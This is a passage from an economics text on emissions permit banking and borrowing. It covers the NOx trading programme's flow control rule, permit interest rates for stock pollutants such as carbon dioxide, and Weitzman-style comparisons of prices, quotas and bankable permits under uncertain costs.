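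Each firm could use this share of its saved permits at full value in the next season. It had to hand in two of its remaining saved permits to cover each ton. The states chose 10% after estimating how much extra fossil-fuel power they might need in a summer when nuclear plants were out of service.

In EPA's illustration, the cap is 300,000 tons and firms have banked 35,000 permits. The ratio is 30,000/35,000, or 0.86. A firm with 1,000 saved permits can use 860 of them at one per ton and the other 140 at two per ton, so they cover 930 tons.

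The rule made a spike in emissions more expensive but didn't rule one out. Firms carried 78,746 saved permits into the 2002 season, when the ratio was 0.27. If they had used them all, the permits would have covered about 50,000 tons, putting emissions more than a fifth above the cap.

Flow control also does the opposite of modified banking, which would have given savers extra permits. This is partly because Kling and Rubin were concerned with firms that borrow and pollute too much early on, while the states were concerned with firms using saved permits in a hot summer, when each ton does more harm. Discounting saved permits can be right in the states' case. If marginal damage in the example's second period doubled to four-thirds of emissions, the best emissions level for that period would be 42.9 units, at a price of $57. Regulators would then have to cut the number of saved permits by an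 eighth, or firms would save too many.

However, a discount on those grounds should depend on the weather, but the states tied theirs to the size of the bank. A firm that used saved permits in a mild summer faced the same ratio as in a hot one. Firms also didn't know the ratio when they decided how many permits to save, because EPA set it afterward. Farrell describes the resulting paradox, in which each firm wanted the total bank to be small, so that the discount wouldn't apply, and its own share to be large.

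Flow control applied in every season from 2000 to 2002, as the bank grew from 43,585 permits after the first season to 94,163 after the last. Emissions stayed below the cap throughout. EPA calls this consistent with the rule's purpose but doesn't attribute it to the rule, because the states were also phasing in the programme and preparing to move to a larger one. It concludes that flow control "had little impact on emission levels".

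Firms surrendered 26,505 permits at the two-for-one rate even though emissions were below the cap. EPA traced about 90% of these to the coming change of programme. Permits from 1999, and some later ones in Pennsylvania and Maryland, were about to lose all value, so firms used them to cover half a ton each before they did. The remaining 2,600 or so were less than 0.5% of all permits surrendered in the three years.

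Even these 2,600 permits are hard to explain by a need to pollute. Saved permits sold for about $150 to $250 less than current ones. If a current permit cost $1,000, a firm could sell two saved permits for $750 to $850 each instead of handing them in, buy one current permit, and keep $500 to $700. Many firms probably didn't think this was worth the trouble, as the median transaction involved only six permits. Industrial plants, which had less experience of permit markets than power companies, produced about 6% of emissions but handed in about a quarter of the 2,600 permits. The discount did affect prices, but much of its direct cost fell on firms that were bad at trading.

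The larger programme, which began in 2003 and eventually covered most of the eastern United States, kept the rule. By 2008 the ratio had fallen to 0.22, yet flow control removed only 1,329 extra permits that year, out of 482,476 that firms surrendered, according to EPA's *The NOx Budget Trading Program* (2015). Emissions were 9% below the cap and the bank had reached 273,208 permits. The spike the rule was meant to prevent never happened, so we can't tell from its record how well it would have worked. When another programme replaced it in 2009, EPA dropped flow control and let firms use the old permits one for one with no time limit.

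The length of the season was a bigger problem. Ozone does most of its harm in episodes of two to five days, but firms had five months to balance their emissions against their permits. A ton emitted on a cool day in May cost a firm the same as a ton emitted on the hottest day in July. Using hourly data for large power plants in the region, Farrell (2003), in *Temporal Hotspots in Emission Trading Programs*, found that their emissions over the season fell by 29% between 1998 and 2001. Emissions in the worst single hour fell by only 6%, and that peak had been rising again since 1999.

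EPA found a better result in daily figures. Average and peak emissions were both nearly a third lower in 2002 than in 1997–98. EPA also reports that on the ten days of highest electricity demand, plants emitted 44% less NOx per unit of fuel in 2008 than in 2003. The seasonal cap evidently lowered peak emissions along with the rest, though it gave firms no reason to cut more on days when emissions did more harm.

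EPA mentions a proposal called "smarter trading". Regulators would use forecasts of weather and atmospheric chemistry to vary the price of NOx permits from day to day, so that emitting a ton of NOx would cost more when it was likely to form more ozone.

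## Setting the exchange rate when harm depends on the accumulated stock

Suppose the 120 units in the two-period example are a poison that never breaks down, and the harm depends only on the total left at the end. Firms that can borrow still emit 64.4 units in the first period and 55.6 in the second, and they still save $17.8. But the final total is 120 with or without borrowing, so borrowing does no extra harm and society keeps the whole $17.8.

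The best split of emissions between periods is then the cheapest one, which firms find themselves when permits exchange one for one. The government still has to choose the total, which is right if one more unit at the end would do $44.4 of harm, the same amount firms pay to avoid a unit in the second period.

Most pollutants that accumulate also do harm along the way, and that changes the answer.

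### Harm that starts at once and never stops

Suppose each unit stays in the environment for ever and does $8 of harm in every period, starting with the one in which a firm emits it. Each period counts for 1.25 times less than the one before, so the present value of the harm is

8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + … = $40.

A unit emitted in the second period also does $40 of harm, valued in that period, which is worth $32 today. Firms should therefore cut until cutting the last unit costs $40 in each period, and the best path is 60 units in both.

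If firms borrow 4.4 permits, society loses $17.8, the same as with linear flow harm, even though the flow pollutant vanished at the end of each period and this one never does. To justify one-for-one exchange, the regulator therefore has to know how much harm the stock does between the two dates, not just that the pollutant accumulates.

### The permit interest rate for a stock pollutant

Economists worked out the best emissions path for a stock pollutant before anyone designed a scheme for getting firms to follow it. In *The economics of controlling stock pollutants*, Falk and Mendelsohn (1993) treated a cut in emissions as an investment, because it costs money now and reduces harm in every later year. They concluded that, at each date, firms should cut emissions until the marginal cost equals the present value of all the harm that one more unit would do. Since part of that unit decays each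 year, later harms are discounted at the discount rate plus the decay rate. As the stock grows and each unit does more harm, the cuts should get deeper.

Falk and Mendelsohn applied this to greenhouse gases over 150 years and recommended moderate cuts at first, with the possibility of much larger ones later. According to Hasegawa and Salant, the simulation in effect assumed that the stock would do no harm after year 150. At a discount rate of 5% and a decay rate of 1%, this assumption hardly affects the value of a cut today. But the simulation would count only 45% of the harm from a unit emitted in year 140, so the simulated policy would become too lax towards the end. Leiby and Rubin corrected this by adding a value for the harm that the remaining stock does after the programme ends.

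They also worked out how a permit market could follow the best path. Their rule for the permit interest rate comes from comparing a unit emitted today with one emitted next year. Let M be the harm that one more unit in the stock does this year, and let V be the present value of all the harm that a unit emitted next year would do. A unit emitted today does M of harm this year. By next year a share γ of it has decayed, and the remaining 1 − γ does (1 − γ)V of harm, so the total is M + (1 − γ)V.

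If a firm saves today's unit and emits 1 + r units next year, total harm stays the same when

(1 + r)V = M + (1 − γ)V,

which gives

r = M/V − γ.

Leiby and Rubin describe the rate as current marginal stock damage divided by the discounted value of future marginal stock damage, minus the decay rate. In the example with harm of $8 a period, M is 8, V is 32 and nothing decays, so r is 25% per period. At this rate, firms have no reason to move away from 60 and 60.

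The fraction M/V measures how much harm a year's delay avoids. But delay also gives a unit less time to decay, which increases harm. The sign of r depends on which effect is larger.

### How the rate depends on when the harm falls

If marginal stock damage is constant, the permit interest rate equals the discount rate. Take a pollutant that does $6 of harm per unit each year, with a discount rate of 5% and a decay rate of 1%. V is then 6/0.06, or $100, and r is 6% − 1% = 5%. If the pollutant decays at 10% a year, V falls to $40 and r is 15% − 10%, which is 5% again.

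When marginal damage is constant, the decay rate doesn't affect the exchange rate, because a unit emitted next year causes the same harm as a unit emitted today, only a year later. The only benefit of waiting is that the harm comes later, and the discount rate measures how much that is worth. The same argument gave the discount rate for flow harm in Kling and Rubin's modified banking, so to set the exchange rate, a regulator doesn't need to know how long the pollutant lasts.

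Marginal damage may grow, for instance because the stock is rising and each addition does more harm than the last, or because more people and property are exposed to it. A unit emitted next year then does more harm at every stage of its life than a unit emitted today does at the same stage. If marginal damage grows at a rate g, the permit interest rate is the discount rate minus g. With a discount rate of 5% and growth of 2%, it is 3%. The formula gives the same result. If the decay rate is still 1% and M is $4, V is about $100, so M/V is about 4%, and subtracting the 1% decay rate leaves 3%.

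If marginal damage grows at the discount rate, r is zero and one-for-one exchange is right. If it grows faster, r is negative, and firms that save permits should lose some of them each year.

If the stock does no harm until a later date, M is zero until then, so r is −γ. With a decay rate of 1%, a firm that saves 100 permits should have 99 a year later and about 82 after twenty years. The number should fall because a unit emitted today will have partly decayed before the harm begins, while a unit emitted just before that date will still be almost whole. One-for-one exchange is right only if nothing decays, as with the poison at the start of this section.

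The rate may have to change abruptly when the harm starts. Suppose a chemical is harmless until it reaches a town's groundwater in 2050, after which each unit in the stock does the same harm every year. With the same 5% discount rate and 1% decay rate, the right permit interest rate is −1% until 2050 and 5% afterwards.

### What the rule gives for carbon dioxide

The decay rate for carbon dioxide should be close to zero, even though the gas gradually leaves the air, because its effect on temperature does not fade at the same pace. *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions* (Groom and Venmans, 2024) traces the effect of removing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 and releasing it again in 2070. The effect on the amount in the air shrinks by 30% after ten years and by about 60% after fifty. But the effect on temperature appears within about five years and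 stays roughly constant until the gas is released, then soon vanishes.

Dietz and Venmans (2018), in *Cumulative carbon emissions and economic policy*, attribute the steady temperature effect to two processes that offset each other. The oceans absorb some of the carbon, which reduces warming, but they also warm slowly, which delays it. Both processes depend on the mixing of surface water with deep water, so they run at similar speeds. Warming is therefore roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide emitted so far.

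Because the harm depends on warming, the formula should use the decay rate of the warming, which is approximately zero. However, some climate models show noticeable warming or cooling after emissions stop, and this approximation doesn't hold for short-lived greenhouse gases.

With no decay, the permit interest rate is M/V. Groom and Venmans reach the same rule by starting from the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm done by one more tonne. This cost grows at the discount rate minus the ratio of current marginal damage to the social cost. Since a warmer year does some harm, the social cost must grow more slowly than the discount rate, and permit interest must be positive.

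In Dietz and Venmans's central case, the best carbon price starts at $44 a tonne and reaches $729 after a century. It rises by 3.0% a year at first and by 2.7% at the end, partly because climate damage grows with the economy. Their parameters imply a discount rate of 3.8%, which is 1.1% for impatience plus 1.35 times income growth of 2%, because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. They state a rate of about 3.1%, but their formula and price paths fit 3.8%. Subtracting the price's growth rate from the 3.8% discount rate gives permit interest of about 0.8% a year at first and 1.1% after a century.

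Nearly the same answer follows from Groom and Venmans's estimate that keeping a tonne out of the air for 50 years is worth 44% of keeping it out permanently, provided the storage is certain to last. On that estimate, a tonne emitted 50 years from now does 56% as much harm, in present value, as a tonne emitted today. A firm that borrowed 100 permits for 50 years should therefore return about 179, which is interest of 1.2% a year.

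One-for-one exchange is therefore wrong for carbon dioxide, but by only about one percentage point a year. Setting permit interest equal to the discount rate, which would be right if marginal damage were constant, would be wrong by nearly three. Even small errors add up over a century. Dietz and Venmans compare two emissions paths that keep warming below 2°C. The first minimises abatement costs alone, as a market with one-for-one exchange would, and the second also counts the harm done before the limit is reached. Both emit the same total, but the first starts with emissions about 44% higher. Its emissions fall below those of the second after about 50 years and reach zero sooner.

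A temperature limit also brings the permit interest rate closer to zero. For a 2°C limit, Dietz and Venmans split the best price into the social cost of carbon and a premium for using up part of a fixed total. The social cost rises from $41 today to $641 in a century, and the premium rises from $4 to $150. The premium grows at the discount rate, as the permit price does when harm is purely cumulative, so that part of the price needs no permit interest.

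Dietz and Venmans also conclude that the price should follow the ordinary Hotelling path when the only aim is to stay below a temperature limit. Other economists would let it rise at the discount rate plus the decay rate. That rule follows from the case with no harm until a later date, and it would be right if earlier carbon had more time to lose its effect. But earlier emissions also use up the oceans' capacity to absorb carbon. In their view, this and the short delay before warming together roughly cancel the effect of decay.

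### Whether delay deserves any credit

Brander and Broekhoff (2023), in *Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions*, dispute that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide later is better than emitting it early. They argue that long-term temperature depends mainly on cumulative emissions, and that a delayed tonne accumulates in the air like any other.

If the only aim is to stay below a final temperature, removing a tonne now and releasing it later has no net value. The carbon price then rises at the discount rate, so the later release costs as much in present value as the removal saves. Groom and Venmans accept this but reply that it leaves out the damage from warming in the meantime. Keeping a tonne out of the air from 2030 to 2080 makes those fifty years slightly cooler, which benefits people alive then even if the temperature in 2100 is the same.

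I find no way around that reply unless harm before the final date counts for nothing.

The objection is partly valid, however, because paying for delay can raise total emissions. At Groom and Venmans's rate, a company can offset one tonne of permanent emissions by storing 2.3 tonnes for 50 years. When the storage ends, the 2.3 tonnes return to the air and the extra tonne is still there.

The exchange rate also depends on the accounting method. A 50-year delay is worth anywhere from 42% to more than 90% of a permanent cut under methods that compare physical quantities, such as the amount of gas in the air over a century. Groom and Venmans criticise these methods for ignoring everything after year 100 and for treating all earlier years alike.

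Burning wood pellets made from an old forest for heat is a form of borrowing, because the carbon enters the air at once and new trees take decades to reabsorb it. Such pellets are 50% better than fossil fuel under one physical method, but 7% better when Groom and Venmans count the damage done while the trees regrow.

### Pollutants that do both kinds of harm

Leiby and Rubin show that a single permit interest rate can still lead firms to the best path for a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide, which harms both lungs and lakes. The best permit price is the sum of the two harms, and the right interest rate is an average of the rates each harm would need alone, weighted by that harm's share of the price.

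Suppose a tonne does $300 of harm to lungs and, in present value, $100 of harm to lakes. If the right interest rate is 5% for the harm to lungs and 1% for the harm to lakes, the combined rate is 4%. As the lakes get worse and their share of the harm grows, the rate should fall.

A regulator could instead issue a separate permit for each harm and require firms to hand in one of each per tonne. Lung permits would earn 5% and lake permits 1%, and neither rate would have to change when the shares changed. But firms would have to manage two accounts, and the regulator would have to set two totals correctly. If it issued far too many lake permits, their price would fall to zero and only the lung permits would limit emissions.

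### When firms discount more than society

The analysis so far has used the same discount rate for firms and society. Firms often use a higher rate, for example because their investors want compensation for risk. They then delay more of their cuts than is best for society, even when harm is purely cumulative.

In the two-period example, suppose firms divide second-period costs by 1.5 while society divides them by 1.25. With one-for-one exchange, the permit price rises from $32 to $48, and firms emit 68 units and then 52. At society's discount rate, this saves $6.4 compared with emitting 60 units in each period without exchange, while the best split would save $17.8. If firms used a factor above about 1.57, one-for-one exchange would be worse than no exchange.

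The regulator can correct this with permit interest of 20%, since 1.5/1.25 is 1.2. For yearly rates, the correction is roughly the difference between the two discount rates:

r = M/V − γ + (firms' discount rate − society's discount rate).

If firms discount at 8% and society at 5%, a pollutant that would otherwise need an interest rate of 1% needs about 4%. A pollutant that causes cumulative harm and does not decay would otherwise justify one-for-one exchange, but here it needs an interest rate of about 3%.

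The correction is right only if the reasons for the firms' higher discount rate don't apply to society. If firms discount heavily because new equipment may fail, and society would bear that loss too, society's calculation should include part of the difference between the two rates.

### When the caps come from a negotiation

All these rates rest on the assumption that the government issues the best total number of permits. International climate caps result from bargaining, so Leiby and Rubin also look for the best exchange rate when the caps are not optimal. They account for how firms will respond and use a small numerical model of greenhouse gases to illustrate the possible gains.

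The problem with permit interest is that it changes total emissions. The next table again uses the pollutant that does $8 of harm per unit in every period. Its last three columns show how much the cost to society (abatement plus harm) exceeds the minimum.

| Permits issued | Total emissions at 25% interest | One-for-one exchange | Permit interest of 25% | One-for-one, with $8 rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
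| 60, then 60 | 120.0 | 17.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 80, then 40 | 124.4 | 17.8 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 40, then 80 | 115.6 | 17.8 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 90, then 50 | 144.4 | 106.7 | 134.4 | 88.9 |
| 50, then 90 | 135.6 | 106.7 | 54.4 | 88.9 |

The best total is 120 permits, so a government that issues 90 and then 50 has issued 20 too many. If saved permits earn 25% interest, firms save 17.8 permits from the first period and receive 4.4 more. This improves the timing of emissions but raises a total that was already too high, and society is worse off than with one-for-one exchange. The best interest rate for this schedule is about −3%.

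If the government issues 50 permits and then 90, the same 25% rate helps a good deal. Firms want to borrow, and the interest they owe removes 4.4 permits from a total that was too high. A regulator who inherits a negotiated cap therefore needs to know both how the harm develops and whether firms will save or borrow.

In the last column, interest is paid in money rather than permits, so shifting emissions in time doesn't change their total. Groom and Venmans propose something similar for companies that emit carbon now and promise to remove it later. Such a company would pay the marginal damage for each year its carbon stays in the air. With permits, a borrower would return one permit for each one borrowed and pay $8 for the period in between, while a saver would receive $8.

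Under this rule, total emissions always equal the number of permits issued, and firms choose the best timing for that total. The rule can't correct a cap that is too loose, so the loss is still $88.9 when the government issues 140 permits. The government would also need money to pay savers, such as $160 if it issued 80 permits and then 40. One-for-one return keeps the final stock unchanged only if the pollutant doesn't decay.

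With long loans, a company may also go bankrupt before it repays. Groom and Venmans suggest collecting the rent in advance. For carbon dioxide, they put the rent at 24% of the social cost of carbon for a 25-year delay and 44% for a 50-year delay.

### What the regulator has to know

Leiby and Rubin acknowledge that their system requires a great deal of information. The regulator must know the marginal damage from the stock and any marginal damage from the flow along the best path, and how fast each is changing. Finding that path requires knowing all firms' combined cost of cutting emissions. They concede that a regulator with that much knowledge might prefer to issue the best number of permits for each period and ban banking and borrowing.

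The interest rate is easier to estimate than the number of permits, however, because it depends on a ratio. If every harm were twice as large, M and V would both double, and r would stay the same for the same path of emissions. Groom and Venmans make this point about the value of delay. They divide the value of a temporary cut by that of a permanent one, which cancels out two of the most disputed numbers in climate economics, the warming caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide and the slope of the damage curve.

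The cancellation is only partial when the best path changes, but Dietz and Venmans's results suggest that the remaining effect is modest. The damage coefficient in their high-damage case is four times that in their low-damage case, which raises today's best carbon price from $26 to $68. The price initially grows at 3.2% a year in the low case and 2.8% in the high one. With a discount rate of 3.8%, the permit interest rate therefore starts at 0.6% in the low case and 1.0% in the high one.

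The exchange rate depends on the discount rate. If marginal damage grows at a fixed rate, each percentage point added to the discount rate adds a point to permit interest. At a discount rate of zero, the total harm from a permanent tonne of carbon dioxide is infinite, and Groom and Venmans find that any temporary delay is then worth nothing by comparison. Two regulators who agree about all of a pollutant's physical effects can therefore still disagree about whether to charge for borrowing if only one of them discounts the future.

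## Choosing between bankable permits, fixed quotas and a price when costs are uncertain

In the examples so far, the regulator has known what it costs firms to cut emissions. In practice, a gas shortage, a recession or cheaper solar panels can change those costs after the regulator has set the rules, and firms usually notice first. If firms can move permits between periods, they can act on what they know.

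This version of the two-period example adds uncertain costs and omits discounting, so firms can't lower the present value of their costs by delaying abatement. Marginal abatement cost is still 100 − E in the second period, but in the first it is 100 + θ − E, where the shock θ is +20 or −20 with equal chance. Firms learn θ before they choose their emissions, but the regulator must set the policy for both periods without knowing it. One more unit does $40 of harm when emissions are 60, so the best plan on average is still 60 units in each period.

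The regulator could carry out this plan with a fixed quota, issuing 60 permits in each period and letting unused ones expire. It could issue the same number of permits but let firms save and borrow them one for one. Or it could charge a fixed price of $40 a unit, either through a tax or by selling unlimited permits at that price. Emissions average 60 in each period under all three policies, but firms respond differently to the shock under each.

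### A price or a fixed quota

Suppose cutting emissions turns out to be expensive, so θ is +20. Under the quota, firms still emit 60 units, and the last unit they avoid costs them $60. Under the price, they emit 80, because they stop cutting once the next cut would cost more than $40.

With the flow harm from the earlier section, where marginal damage is two-thirds of emissions, the best level is now 72 units, at which marginal cost and marginal damage are both $48. The quota allows 12 units too few and the price allows 8 too many. The price does better because the 20 extra units save firms $1,000 and do $933 of harm, a net gain of about $67 over the quota. When θ is −20, firms under the price cut 20 units more than the quota requires, and the gain is the same.

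If the damage curve is three times as steep, with marginal damage still $40 at 60 units but rising by $2 with each further unit, the best response to the shock is only 66.7 units. The quota comes much closer to that level than the price does, and the price does $200 worse than the quota.

Martin Weitzman worked out the general rule in 1974. As Heutel (2018), in *Bankable Prices*, writes it, the expected gain in one period from using a price instead of a quota is

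σ²(c − b) / 2c²,

where σ² is the variance of the cost shock, c is the slope of the marginal abatement cost curve and b is the slope of the marginal damage curve. In the example σ² is 400 and c is 1, so the gain is 200(1 − b). A price is better if marginal damage is flatter than marginal abatement cost, and a quota is better if it is steeper. A larger shock makes the choice matter more but doesn't change the answer.

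The formula assumes straight-line curves and a shock that moves the whole cost curve up or down without changing its slope. It has no term for uncertainty about damage, because firms don't respond to damage under either policy. Even a large mistake by the regulator about damage therefore causes the same loss under both.

That changes when costs and damage tend to rise together. Robert Stavins gave the example of a sunny day, which makes it harder to prevent ozone and also sends more people outdoors to breathe it. Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, gives the rule for a competitive market: a tax is better than a quota if and only if

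1 − 2λ > b/c,

where λ is how much marginal damage rises, on average, when marginal abatement cost rises by a dollar. In the example with a damage slope of two-thirds, λ only has to exceed one-sixth to reverse the ranking. If a $20 rise in cost comes with a rise of more than $3.33 in the harm done by each unit, the quota is better. The same correlation worried the north-eastern states that ran the NOx market, where firms most wanted extra permits in the summers when emissions did the most harm.

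### Bankable permits fall in between

If firms can borrow permits when θ is +20, they borrow 10 and emit 70 units, then 50. Marginal abatement cost is then $50 in both periods, and firms save $100 compared with the quota. But uneven emissions increase flow harm. The extra damage is $100 times the slope of the damage curve, or $67 when the slope is two-thirds and $200 when it is 2. Bankable permits are therefore $33 better than the quota in the first case and $100 worse in the second. If θ is −20, firms bank 10 permits instead, and the figures are the same.

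Yates and Cronshaw (2001) analyze a two-period model in which the regulator sets the number of permits and the permit interest rate at the start, without knowing firms' costs in either period. According to Hasegawa and Salant, they proved that, with quadratic costs and damage and some further conditions, letting firms bank and borrow permits helps society if and only if the marginal damage curve is flatter than the marginal abatement cost curve. This is also Weitzman's condition for preferring a price to a quota.

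Yates and Cronshaw assumed that firms know the cost shock in each period. Feng and Zhao (2006) assumed that a firm knows only its first-period shock and uses it to predict the next one, and they also found that the answer depends on the two slopes. The example suggests that this is because knowing less makes firms move fewer permits, which shrinks the effect without changing its sign. If firms expect half of a $20 shock to last into the second period, they borrow 5 permits instead of 10, since permits will probably be scarce then too. The expected gain then falls from $33 to about $8 when flow harm has a slope of two-thirds, and the expected loss falls from $100 to $25 when the slope is 2.

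*Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) shows that in the simplest extension of the 1974 model, either a fixed price or a fixed quota does better than permits that can be banked and borrowed, unless the marginal cost and marginal damage curves are equally steep, in which case all three policies tie. The model assumes that harm depends on each period's emissions, that firms know their costs two full periods before the regulator does, and that the regulator can never revise its policy.

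The formulas that Heutel derives for the same model give a short proof. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the cost shocks in the two periods. The gain from bankable permits over a fixed quota equals the gain from a price multiplied by

variance of (θ₁ − θ₂) / [2 × (variance of θ₁ + variance of θ₂)].

This fraction is always between zero and one, so bankable permits always perform somewhere between the other two policies. Relative to fixed quotas, they never gain or lose more than a price does. With a single shock, as in the example, the fraction is one-half.

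Under a price, firms can respond to the cost in each period. Under bankable permits, they can respond only to the difference in cost between periods, because the total number of permits is fixed. If costs rise by $20 in both periods, firms gain nothing by moving permits, and the outcome is the same as under a quota. If the cost shocks in the two periods are equally large and have a correlation of 0.8, banking achieves only a tenth of the savings that a price would achieve over a quota.

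The 2020 journal version of the paper added "can" to the title's claim that prices or quantities dominate. The qualification was justified because the result depends on both the kind of harm and the regulator's inability to learn.

### When only the total matters

Suppose the 120 units are again a poison that never breaks down, and the harm depends only on the final total. One more unit does $40 of harm when the total is 120, and marginal damage rises by b dollars with each further unit. Bankable permits still save firms $100 by letting them move 10 units between periods. Because the total stays at 120, this causes no extra damage, and society gains the full $100 whatever the value of b.

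A price still saves firms $200, but it lets the total rise to 140 or fall to 100, which adds $200 × b to expected damage. Its gain over a fixed quota is therefore $200 × (1 − b). Bankable permits do better than the price when b is above one-half, and they always do better than the quota.

The table shows expected gains over the fixed quota. The last column gives the gain a regulator could achieve if it knew the shock in advance.

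| Kind of harm | Slope of marginal damage | Bankable permits | Fixed price | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 2/3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 120.0 |
| Flow | 2 | −100.0 | −200.0 | 66.7 |
| Cumulative | 1/4 | 100.0 | 150.0 | 166.7 |
| Cumulative | 2/3 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 142.9 |
| Cumulative | 2 | 100.0 | −200.0 | 120.0 |

When harm is cumulative and the damage slope is two-thirds, bankable permits outperform both fixed quotas and a price, which never happens in Weitzman's model. These figures come from an example with one shock and straight-line curves, so they don't prove that bankable permits suit every pollutant that accumulates.

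The threshold of one-half comes from applying Weitzman's 1974 rule to the total. When firms can spread a cut over two periods, cutting one more unit from the total raises marginal abatement cost by only 50 cents in each, so the cost curve for the total is half as steep as the curve for one period. If firms could spread cuts over ten periods with the same costs, the threshold would fall to one-tenth. A fixed total can therefore be better than a fixed price even when the damage curve is much flatter than the cost curve for one period.

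Now suppose that the stock does harm in both periods, never decays, and has the same marginal damage slope, m, in each. Borrowers pay the money rent described earlier, set to match the harm that the regulator expects from early emissions. Moving 10 units still changes the first-period stock by 10, so bankable permits gain 100 − 50m. A price changes the stock by 20 in both periods and gains 200 − 400m. Bankable permits are best when m is between about 0.29 and 2. Above 2, a fixed quota is best because even a temporary rise in the stock does too much damage.

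The literature on stock pollutants mostly supports this pattern. Heutel reports that Williams (2002) argued for banking with stock pollutants but against it with flow pollutants. In *Taxes Versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, Karp and Hoel (1998) found that when damage depends on the stock, a tax is more likely to outperform a quota the more curved abatement costs are relative to damage, as is also true for flow harm.

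Tarui (2002), in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for Stock Pollutants with Uncertainty*, seems to point the other way. In that model the regulator knows the firms' costs but doesn't know how much of the stock will decay before the second period. Committing to a total at the start and allowing banking and borrowing does no better than setting separate yearly caps as the regulator learns.

The reason, however, is that the regulator has committed to a total. If less of the pollutant decays than expected, a regulator setting yearly caps can issue fewer permits in the second period, but one that has promised a total can't. Tarui shows that bankable permits also reach the best outcome if the regulator can revise the number of permits and sets the policy correctly. Firms in the model face no cost shocks, so they gain little from flexibility over time. In the poison example, by contrast, revising a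 fixed quota after the first period would not help, because the cost shock has passed by then.

### Shocks that last

Changes in the cost of cutting emissions can be temporary, as when a cold winter raises it for a few months, or permanent, as when a better battery lowers it. Newell and Pizer (2003) compared a price with a quota for a stock pollutant when cost shocks can persist, with no banking or borrowing. According to Hasegawa and Salant, Newell and Pizer found that slower decay of the pollutant, faster growth in the harm and more persistent shocks all favour a quota.

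In the poison example, a fixed price has less of an advantage over a quota when cost shocks persist. The advantage is 400 − 400b if a shock of ±20 strikes each period independently, but only 400 − 800b if a single shock lasts through both periods. Firms save the same amount on abatement either way, but a persistent shock pushes emissions in the same direction twice, so the errors add up in the stock instead of partly cancelling. Faster decay would remove some of the first error before the second arrived.

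The marginal damage curve for carbon dioxide is very flat over a year or even a decade, because a year's emissions add little to the stock. For a long time, economists thought this flatness was enough to justify choosing a price over a quota. When Newell and Pizer simulated climate policy, a price produced several times the expected net benefits of a quota.

*Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger 2018, final version 2024) argues that a fixed quota performs better than the slopes of the cost and damage curves alone suggest. Suppose a new technology makes cutting emissions cheaper than the regulator expected. Future emissions will then be lower too, so the stock will be smaller and a tonne emitted today will do less harm. Both curves shift down. Cheaper cuts justify lower emissions, but less harm per tonne justifies higher emissions, so emissions should change less than the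 slopes alone suggest. This makes the error from holding them fixed with a quota smaller.

In the example, suppose the shock of +20 lasts through both periods and harm is cumulative, with a damage slope of 1. This time the regulator observes the shock after the first period and sets the best policy for the second.

If firms emit one more unit in the first period, the regulator cuts half a unit from the second, so total emissions rise by half a unit and marginal damage rises by 50 cents. That is half the slope of the cost curve, so Weitzman's slope rule would favour a price. But the shock also means that firms will emit more in the second period, which raises the harm from a first-period unit by $10. The rule for correlated shocks therefore applies, with λ equal to one-half. Since 1 − 2λ is zero, the quota is better.

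The best path is to emit 66.7 units in each period. A quota leads to emissions of 60 units in the first period and 70 in the second, which costs society $33 more than the best path. A price of $40 in the first period leads to emissions of 80 units and then 60, which costs $133 more than the best path.

Karp and Traeger find that slow adoption makes the effect stronger. If only a few firms install a new technology at first, current costs fall a little but future costs fall a lot, so the damage curve moves further relative to the cost curve. They calibrate a climate model with five-year policy periods and estimate from data on green patents and carbon emissions that firms adopt about 30% of an innovation in the period when it appears.

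In Karp and Traeger's baseline, with a pure rate of time preference of 1.5% a year, quotas are better than taxes if firms adopt less than 30% in that time. The estimate falls on this threshold, so the two policies are nearly tied. The threshold rises to 53% if the climate responds more strongly to emissions and to 80% if damage is more convex. If both are true, or if the rate of time preference is 0.5%, quotas are better at any speed of adoption. These results remove the main reason for thinking that taxes must be better for carbon dioxide, though, as Karp and Traeger acknowledge, they don't show that quotas always are.

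Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, reach a similar conclusion for two economies that share a stock pollutant. Karp argues that positively correlated costs and damage should be the standard assumption even in simple one-period models, if they are used to think about the climate. Karp adds that lax climate policy, now and in the future, makes the harm from each extra tonne rise faster as the stock grows, which favours quotas.

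Karp and Traeger compare taxes with quotas but leave out banking because, they argue, it does little to offset surprises in technology. If a lasting invention makes abatement cheap for a firm this year, it will be cheap next year too, so the firm has no reason to move permits between years. Banking does help with recessions and booms, which pass more quickly. Its value therefore depends on how long the shocks last as well as how long the pollutant persists.

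### A regulator that learns

A regulator can work out a cost shock after the fact from permit prices and emissions. Heutel considers a case in which costs change by the same amount in both periods and the regulator learns of the change between them. The regulator then sets a new policy for the second period, which firms correctly predict.

For the flow pollutant with a damage slope of two-thirds and a shock of +20 in both periods, the best path is to emit 72 units in each period. With a fixed quota, firms emit 60 units in the first period and 72 in the second, after the regulator has corrected the number of permits. With a fixed price, they emit 80 and then 72. With bankable permits, the regulator issues 60 permits in the first period and 84 in the second. Firms expect the larger second issue, so they borrow 12 permits from it and emit 72 units in both periods.

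Bankable permits therefore reach the best possible outcome, a result Heutel credits to Pizer and Prest (2016). In Weitzman's model they are never the best choice because the total is fixed before anyone but the firms knows the costs. Here the regulator fixes the total later, and firms can act on that total before the regulator fixes it.

Heutel adds that a tax can have the same flexibility. Under a "bankable price", a firm may pay the tax on this year's emissions at next year's rate, or on next year's emissions at this year's rate. The regulator sets a very high tax in the first period, so every firm puts off paying. Once the regulator knows the shock, it sets a second-period tax of $48. Firms that anticipated this rate have already emitted 72 units in the first period. Flexibility over time is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer permits to a tax. Heutel knows of no emissions tax that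 works this way, but some retirement accounts similarly let savers pay tax on their gains in a later year.

These outcomes require firms to predict exactly how the regulator will respond, and Heutel concedes that such assumptions "may be seen as heroic". The advantage is smaller if firms are also unsure what future governments will want.

In Heutel's most general case, cost shocks persist only partly, and the regulator learns the first-period shock but never the second. Letting firms choose when to pay then always improves a tax, and letting them bank permits improves a quota unless marginal damage is much steeper than marginal abatement cost. In a simulation based on carbon dioxide, a fixed quota beat bankable permits only when the marginal damage curve was at least 1.8 times as steep as the marginal cost curve.

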